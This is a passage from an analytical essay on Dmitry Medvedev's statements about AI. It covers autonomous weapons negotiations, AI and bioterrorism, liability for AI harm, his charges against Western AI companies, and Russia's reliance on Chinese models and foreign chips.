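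Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, and much of this happened in private, but the agreed result is public. States will try to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to make it binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that others might see the glass as half empty, ABC News reported.

Russia has taken the same position in the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. It voted against resolutions on autonomous weapons in December 2023 and December 2024, both of which passed with more than 150 votes in favour.

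### Where Medvedev and the diplomats differ

Medvedev and Postnikov both start from the laws of war. In *Expert*, Medvedev asked how autonomous weapons fit with the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 and the 1949 Geneva Convention on protecting civilians, and whether such weapons required new treaties. He called this "a rhetorical question".

Medvedev called the question of whether new treaties are needed rhetorical. Given his alarm, the natural reading is that they obviously are, which would put him at odds with the Foreign Ministry, but he may have meant only that he didn't expect an answer. The phrase let him raise the idea of a treaty without asking for one, and TASS's account contains no call for a ban.

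The official argument is partly right. Existing law already forbids deliberate attacks on civilians with any weapon, and an army that knows its drones can't tell an ambulance from a truck shouldn't send them where ambulances drive. But the law is unclear about how much a person must check before a machine attacks. The passages that Russia and the United States reportedly deleted in September would have helped to clarify this. If existing law doesn't require the checks in those passages, it can't guarantee the human control that Medvedev wants, and if it does, Russia had little to lose by keeping them.

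Medvedev could say that autonomous weapons are terrible but that Russia can't give them up while its enemies build them. Many governments think this way about many weapons. But this is an argument against giving them up alone, and under a treaty everyone would give them up together. Russia could reasonably doubt that inspectors would catch cheating, since two drones that look identical can run different software, but the published account of Postnikov's interview doesn't give this as a reason.

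### Biological weapons

Medvedev had already warned about biological weapons before the *Expert* article. On 4 December 2024, after a meeting of a Security Council commission, he wrote that biotechnology offered great benefits but brought the danger of bioterrorism and new biological weapons created with AI. "Today, we cannot tell who will use them or how," he said, according to TASS. He pointed to the combination of AI with synthetic biology (the design and construction of new biological parts and organisms), which could speed up the search for medicines but also increase the risks.

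In one of his more careful statements, Medvedev called for reliable defences against bioterrorism. Knowledge of how a virus infects cells can help someone design a drug or a more dangerous virus, and AI could help people without much training use that knowledge. A terrorist with a good design would still have to make the virus in a laboratory, keep it alive and spread it. The defences Medvedev called for would also be useful against natural epidemics.

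In March 2026 Medvedev accused the United States in *Expert* of building a network of about 400 laboratories with the Pentagon in the Middle East, Southeast Asia, Africa and former Soviet countries. He wrote that their research allowed the country to control the spread of epidemics, and he called the laboratories "dual-use", meaning that their work could serve peaceful or military ends. TASS quoted no evidence for the claim about epidemics. A laboratory that studies dangerous diseases in order to stop them is also dual-use, so the label doesn't show that anyone is making weapons.

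The United States has long denied similar charges. When Russia accused it in March 2022 of supporting biological weapons work in Ukraine, American officials replied that they had helped Ukrainian laboratories detect and prevent disease outbreaks. Nakamitsu told the UN Security Council that the UN was not aware of any biological weapons programmes in Ukraine, though UN officials also said they had no mandate to investigate. Both replies concerned Ukraine. Medvedev's article, four years later, repeated a broader version of the same charge.

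The accusation adds little to his warning about AI. In TASS's summary, the passage on laboratories attributes the new risks to synthetic biology, genome editing and methods of assembling viruses, and doesn't mention AI. If AI does make biological weapons easier to develop, a small group anywhere could pose the danger, even without a foreign laboratory nearby.

### Strategic decisions

On 16 November 2026, the day the Geneva conference opened, Medvedev told "For the Freedom of Nations!" that people were now ready to entrust strategic decisions to digital algorithms and that this was happening everywhere, according to RIA Novosti's paraphrase. He said the main winners could be the owners and managers of the largest multinational corporations, so he may have been thinking more of economic decisions than military ones.

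Robotic systems could make decisions faster than people can judge the consequences, and a clash between two armies using AI could escalate out of control, according to RBC's *Economist предупредил о риске войн, которые люди не успеют остановить* (2026), which relayed an article in The Economist. Even AI that only advises could have this effect if each side's commanders feel they must accept its advice before the enemy acts.

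The danger would be greatest with nuclear weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in December 2024 that countries must avoid combining them with AI at all costs, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*. Neither RIA Novosti's report of Medvedev's November speech nor TASS's summaries of the *Expert* article mention AI in nuclear command. The omission is surprising because he talks about nuclear weapons so often, though he may have addressed the subject elsewhere.

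Medvedev came close to discussing AI in military decisions in July 2025, when he reminded Trump on Telegram of "Dead Hand", the nickname of a 1980s Soviet system meant to allow a retaliatory nuclear strike even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, it uses older automation and leaves the final step to a human crew. Medvedev brought it up as a threat, and Trump announced his submarine deployment the next day.

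## Regulation, Western companies and Russia's own AI

Medvedev's remarks on regulation, made over five years to different audiences, form a single argument that AI needs rules, that Western companies stand in the way, and that Russia must therefore build its own AI. He is right that AI needs rules, but his account of what prevents them leaves out the role of governments, including Russia's. There are also better reasons for Russia to build its own AI than the ones he gives.

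### What he asked for in 2021

On 8 June 2021 Medvedev told a meeting on AI and Russia's national interests that the country needed a position on "sensitive issues". He meant a possible ban on certain forms of AI, limits on its use in some fields, and outside control over its development. In the remarks TASS quoted, he didn't say which forms he would ban. He also wanted ethical recommendations because he thought nobody had dealt with the moral questions, although the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had published principles for AI in 2019.

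He also warned officials not to overdo restrictions. He said Russians know very well how to ban everything, and that the country might ban something important and fall behind.

He had talked this way as prime minister too. At the St Petersburg International Legal Forum, an annual conference he helped launch, he said that trying to regulate everything digital was "counterproductive and unrealistic", according to Government.ru's *The 8th St Petersburg International Legal Forum* (2018). He promised more "regulatory sandboxes", in which a government relaxes some rules for a limited time or place so that companies can test something new. Skolkovo's *Dimitry Medvedev “The Open Innovations” forum breaks stereotypes* (2019) reports that he complained that slow lawmaking had held Russia to 55 driverless test cars, but also said it was good that law never keeps up with technology. The two remarks can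 be reconciled, since the lack of a new law works as a ban if the old law assumes that every car has a driver.

On the same day in June 2021, he called for Russia to play a much larger part in international talks. According to TASS, he named the Council of Europe as one venue, "at least while we are still there". He also suggested that the BRICS countries (then Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) write a joint document that might lead to model laws, which each parliament could copy. His examples included driverless transport and AI in healthcare. He said European countries were busy with such rules but had not invited Russia.

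Some of this happened. Russian technology companies signed a code of AI ethics that October, and the BRICS leaders issued a statement on AI governance in July 2025. Neither is good evidence of his influence, since many other people wanted the same things. Russia left the Council of Europe in March 2022, after invading Ukraine. Two years later the council adopted a convention that Neznamov, Chache and Churilova call the first binding international treaty on AI in *What is “Regulatory Path” for Russia?* (2025).

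### Greed and the missing agreement

By September 2026 Medvedev had apparently given up on international rules. He wrote that the obvious step would be for states to agree on general principles for regulating AI, which would give everyone at least some chance of controlling its development. But RIA Novosti quoted him as writing that the "greed of corporations and the insatiability of human passions" would prevent this. The agency's headline mentioned only the greed, which made the post sound more like an attack on companies than it was.

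States had already agreed on general principles. According to Neznamov and colleagues, 193 countries adopted UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics in November 2021, and the UN General Assembly passed two resolutions on AI in 2024. None of these is binding. Lawyers call such texts "soft law", and Medvedev used to like them. In the Russian Government's *The 7th St Petersburg International Legal Forum* (2017), he said that soft law was often more convenient for dealing with markets that cross borders, though he was also open to new conventions.

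He may have meant binding rules, which are much harder to get. Companies lobby against those, but greed is at most part of the reason they are hard to get. Companies have no vote at the UN, and governments have overruled powerful industries before. In 1987 they agreed to cut production of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, although manufacturers had resisted for years. In the talks on autonomous weapons, governments, including Russia's, blocked binding rules.

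Six weeks later, on 26 October, he again called for international rules. He told the standing committee of "For the Freedom of Nations!" that it should propose initiatives to regulate AI and to help "the countries of the world majority", a Russian official term for the non-Western world, adapt. According to RIA Novosti, he wanted clear rules instead of terms dictated by one side. This isn't strictly a contradiction, because a politician can propose something he expects to fail. His October position is probably closer to what he thinks, because it resembles what he said in 2021.

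### Who pays when AI does harm

At the Legal Forum on 24 June 2026, Medvedev said that people don't fully understand AI and that some specialists think they never will. According to RIA Novosti, he said that lawyers were obliged to regulate it anyway and that legislators had to pass "some laws or other". This is reasonable. Doctors prescribed some medicines for decades before anyone knew how they worked, and regulators could still require trials and punish manufacturers that hid side effects.

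Any such law has to settle who pays for damage. Suppose a hospital buys a program that reads scans, and the program misses a tumour. One possibility is to make the program a legal person, as companies are, so that the patient can sue it. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a similar status, that of "electronic persons", for the most advanced robots.

Suing a program is useful only if the program has money. Somebody would have to provide that money, and if a developer provided very little, a patient with a good claim could have little or nothing to collect. The law could require insurance, but it can require a developer or a hospital to buy it without making the program a person.

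The alternative is to hold people and companies liable, but then someone must decide which ones. RAPSI's *Врач несет ответственность за ошибки в поставленном ИИ диагнозе* (2026) reported that participants in a session on medicine at the same forum concluded that the doctor is responsible, because the doctor makes the final decision. This fits Medvedev's remark in May that humans have the final say over a diagnosis. The rule is simple, but if only the doctor is liable, the developer has less reason to fix the program.

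Under a Vietnamese law in force since March 2026, the developer, the operator or an outsider who interfered with the system may be liable for harm caused by AI, depending on the case, the lawyer Ilya Vasilchuk explained in Izvestia's *Юрист рассказал об ответственности за причиненный ИИ вред* (2026). A country could also make one party pay first and have another cover whatever the first can't afford.

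A Russian deputy justice minister named Fedorov said at the forum that AI can't commit a crime because, however autonomous it is, it has no consciousness or will, RIA Novosti reported. Many countries convict companies of crimes, though companies have no consciousness either. Russia doesn't, so his position at least fits Russian law. It leaves open who pays for damage, which is a matter for civil law. The Moscow lawyer Gennady Uvarkin goes further in *Автономия лица и автономность систем искусственного интеллекта* (2026), saying that such systems will not be recognized as subjects of law at all.

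Medvedev once taught civil law, so he would know these arguments well. The remark RIA Novosti quoted from his June speech doesn't favour either approach. The excerpts the government published from his 2017 and 2018 forum speeches cover topics including blockchain, driverless cars and digital finance, but not legal personality. He may have discussed it elsewhere. In September he predicted that angry victims would sue developers, which assumes that developers can be liable, but he didn't propose a law.

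### His charges against Western companies

Medvedev made the first of his three recent accusations on 28 August 2026, while answering a question at the new media festival. He said the largest AI companies are mostly Western and mostly carry out their governments' wishes, "willingly or unwillingly, carefully or less carefully". According to RIA Novosti, he added that they give Russia's enemy information and targeting data.

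The claim about targeting is true of at least one company. Alex Karp, the chief executive of the American data-analysis company Palantir, said in early 2023 that its software was responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine. Karp was promoting his product and may have exaggerated its role, but he openly acknowledged that it was used for targeting. It is fair to call this hostile to Russia, but Medvedev didn't address whether it is wrong to help a country that Russia invaded.

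The claim about obedience is weaker. A company can sell software to Ukraine because it wants the money or supports the cause, without instructions from Washington. Owners also make their own decisions, as Elon Musk did in 2022 when he refused a Ukrainian request to switch on his Starlink satellite service around Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. And because Medvedev's charge includes companies that serve their governments unwillingly, it's hard to think of evidence he would accept against it.

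Medvedev's accusation would apply at least as well to Russian companies. The state controls Sber, and if Yandex's managers had changed their chatbot to please Medvedev after his threat in 2024, they would have done what he now accuses Western companies of doing. In China, a 2017 law requires organizations to support the state's intelligence work.

His second charge, made on 26 October, was that Western technology corporations, and now AI corporations too, made it harder to keep the personal data of people who use public chatbots safe, according to RIA Novosti. The concern has some basis. People type in their symptoms, debts and family quarrels, and the company may store all of it. In March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, and Italy's data protection authority blocked the service for several weeks that spring. But the risk applies to any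 company that keeps private information, not only Western ones. In January 2025 the Italian authority also blocked DeepSeek, which is Chinese.

Russia is a poor example of how to avoid that risk. Legislation that Putin signed in 2016 requires telecom and internet companies to store people's messages for months and give the security services access. A Russian who criticizes the government might well prefer a foreign company to hold their data. OpenAI and Anthropic don't officially offer their chatbots in Russia, so the charge matters more to the foreign politicians Medvedev was addressing than to people in Russia.

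The third charge was neocolonialism. In the 16 November speech in which he called AI a tool of domination, Medvedev also said that American technology giants were exploiting the subject to get personal data, RIA Novosti reported. The business newspaper Vedomosti reported the domination charge the same day. Medvedev had been making the wider argument for some time without mentioning AI. In June he told the Legal Forum that the West should pay reparations for colonial and neocolonial practices since the Age of Discovery, as quoted in Meduza's *SPILF was founded by a reform-era president* (2026).

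Governments with no need to flatter Moscow have a similar worry. In a UN Security Council debate on AI in December 2024, Algeria's representative said that the growing divide in AI was "about sovereignty itself", according to the United Nations. If a country's schools, courts and tax office all ran on one American company's model, the company could raise the price or cut off the service, on its own or on Washington's orders. Some of the work behind the models also looks like the old pattern of rich countries using low-paid labour in poorer ones. In 2023 Time magazine reported that a contractor for OpenAI had paid Kenyans less than two dollars an hour to label disturbing text.

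But domination is difficult when customers have alternatives. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said in the same UN debate that his company was giving its models away for free. LeCun had an interest in praising them, but a government that downloads such a model and runs it on its own machines doesn't have to fear that someone will switch it off. Chinese companies also give away strong models. The machines are harder to replace, since most of the best AI chips are American designs.

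Medvedev's charge would also apply to Russia's own plans. According to Neznamov and colleagues, the national AI strategy's aims include promoting Russian technology and ethical standards abroad, and Russia's delegate told the UN in 2024 that the strategy provides for technical help to the global South and East. Medvedev could say that Russia offers its help on equal terms, but American companies say the same about theirs.

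### Staying in the race

Medvedev has made few positive proposals about AI. In the February 2026 interview he said that AI could change people's lives and that he hoped Russia would succeed with it. He named the United States, China, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and several European countries as making progress on generative AI, though he said these were "not full-fledged systems yet", according to TASS.

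His comparison with the nuclear powers is questionable. Russia, the four countries he named and "several" in Europe already make seven or eight. He left out South Korea, Canada, Israel, India and Japan, where companies have also built models, and adding them brings the total above the nine countries that have nuclear weapons. He would be right if he meant only countries whose systems are close to the best in the world, but that group would have had very few members in early 2026, and it's doubtful that Russia was one of them.

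The comparison with nuclear weapons is also misleading because the nuclear powers try hard to keep others from getting the bomb, while some leading AI companies publish their models for anyone to download. A country can therefore have quite good AI without having invented it.

Part of Russia's "own" AI is Chinese. Yandex said in February 2025 that it had built YandexGPT 5 Pro, one of its main models, on Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Sber says it trained its GigaChat models from scratch, but a large version it released in November 2025 followed the design of China's DeepSeek. Developers everywhere borrow from each other in this way.

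Russia's dependence on foreign chips is worse. Sber built its best-known supercomputers before the war with processors from the American company Nvidia. Since February 2022 the United States has banned the sale of advanced chips to Russia, and the Taiwanese manufacturer that made Russia's own processors has stopped supplying them. Russian buyers now rely heavily on intermediaries in other countries, which is expensive and could end if those countries came under enough pressure. Even the V2U, the drone that seems to choose its own targets, contained a Chinese computer with an Nvidia module, according to Ukrainian military intelligence.

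These restrictions are the best argument for sovereign AI, better than Medvedev's remarks about greed or colonialism. A country whose rivals have cut it off needs a substitute, whatever the companies' motives. At the festival in August, Medvedev said that Russia should invest in its own hardware and software. He also said that building a firewall or an "iron curtain" would be unnecessary and unproductive, according to Life.ru's *Медведев призвал развивать российские технологии без «железного занавеса»* (2026). He was talking about technology in general. The advice was sensible, but Russia had by then been blocking Facebook and Instagram for more than four years.

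For now, the most likely result is that Russia depends less on American companies and more on Chinese ones. Medvedev does not mention this in any of his three charges. In 2021 he called cooperation within BRICS "very promising" because China's AI was so advanced.

### How this compares with official policy

Putin approved the national AI strategy in October 2019, when Medvedev was prime minister, and amended it in February 2024. According to Neznamov and colleagues, who all work for Sber, the number of areas marked for regulation rose from nine to 28. Much of this regulation is meant to help developers. The government wants to give them more data, remove "unjustified" limits on large generative models and settle how far developers are responsible for them. By 2025 it had also set up 16 sandboxes, mostly in transport and health, under a law passed a few months after Medvedev left office. He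 had promised such zones in 2018.

Public discussion of a general AI law began in February 2025, and a working group met in the State Duma, the lower house of parliament. Russia still had no such law when Neznamov and colleagues published their article later that year. Medvedev's call for legislation in June 2026 suggests that he thought the work was unfinished. In the passage RIA Novosti quoted, he didn't mention the draft or say what a law should contain. Two days later Anton Kobyakov, an adviser to Putin, made a similar point, saying that law had to adapt to new technology, including AI, RIA Novosti reported.

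His October complaint about one side dictating the rules is also standard Russian diplomacy. In the UN debate of December 2024, Russia's delegate objected to countries that impose rules on others while exempting themselves, and said algorithms should reflect the "cultural and national specifics of each civilization". The attack on American companies as neocolonialists is harsher, and closer to party politics than diplomacy.

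Medvedev differs more from official policy on the spread of AI within Russia. Neznamov and colleagues report that under the revised strategy, companies will have to introduce AI to receive subsidies, and that the government wants AI in all its national projects. This is in tension with his March warning about AI in charge of large production sites. The two are compatible if companies use AI for paperwork and don't let it control a reactor. But a factory that needs the subsidy has a reason to install AI quickly, and Medvedev didn't suggest exempting dangerous plants.

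Some officials sound more anxious than Medvedev on the question of isolation, and people with such fears are more likely to want a firewall. According to Meduza, deputy justice minister Oleg Sviridenko told the Legal Forum that AI might take over the work of "foreign agents" on an internet dominated by the "Anglo-Saxons" and deal a big blow to state sovereignty.

Medvedev and Dmitry Polyansky, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, differ most sharply on the AI race. In September 2025 Polyansky told the Security Council that rushing to outpace geopolitical rivals with a technology nobody fully understands or controls might pose an existential risk, as the arms race does. According to TASS's *Russia’s permanent mission to UN warns of existential risks for humanity*, he nevertheless thought it was too early for the council to take up the matter and preferred other UN forums, including the talks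 on autonomous weapons. Less than five months later, Medvedev told his interviewers that Russia was in the race and mustn't fall too far behind.
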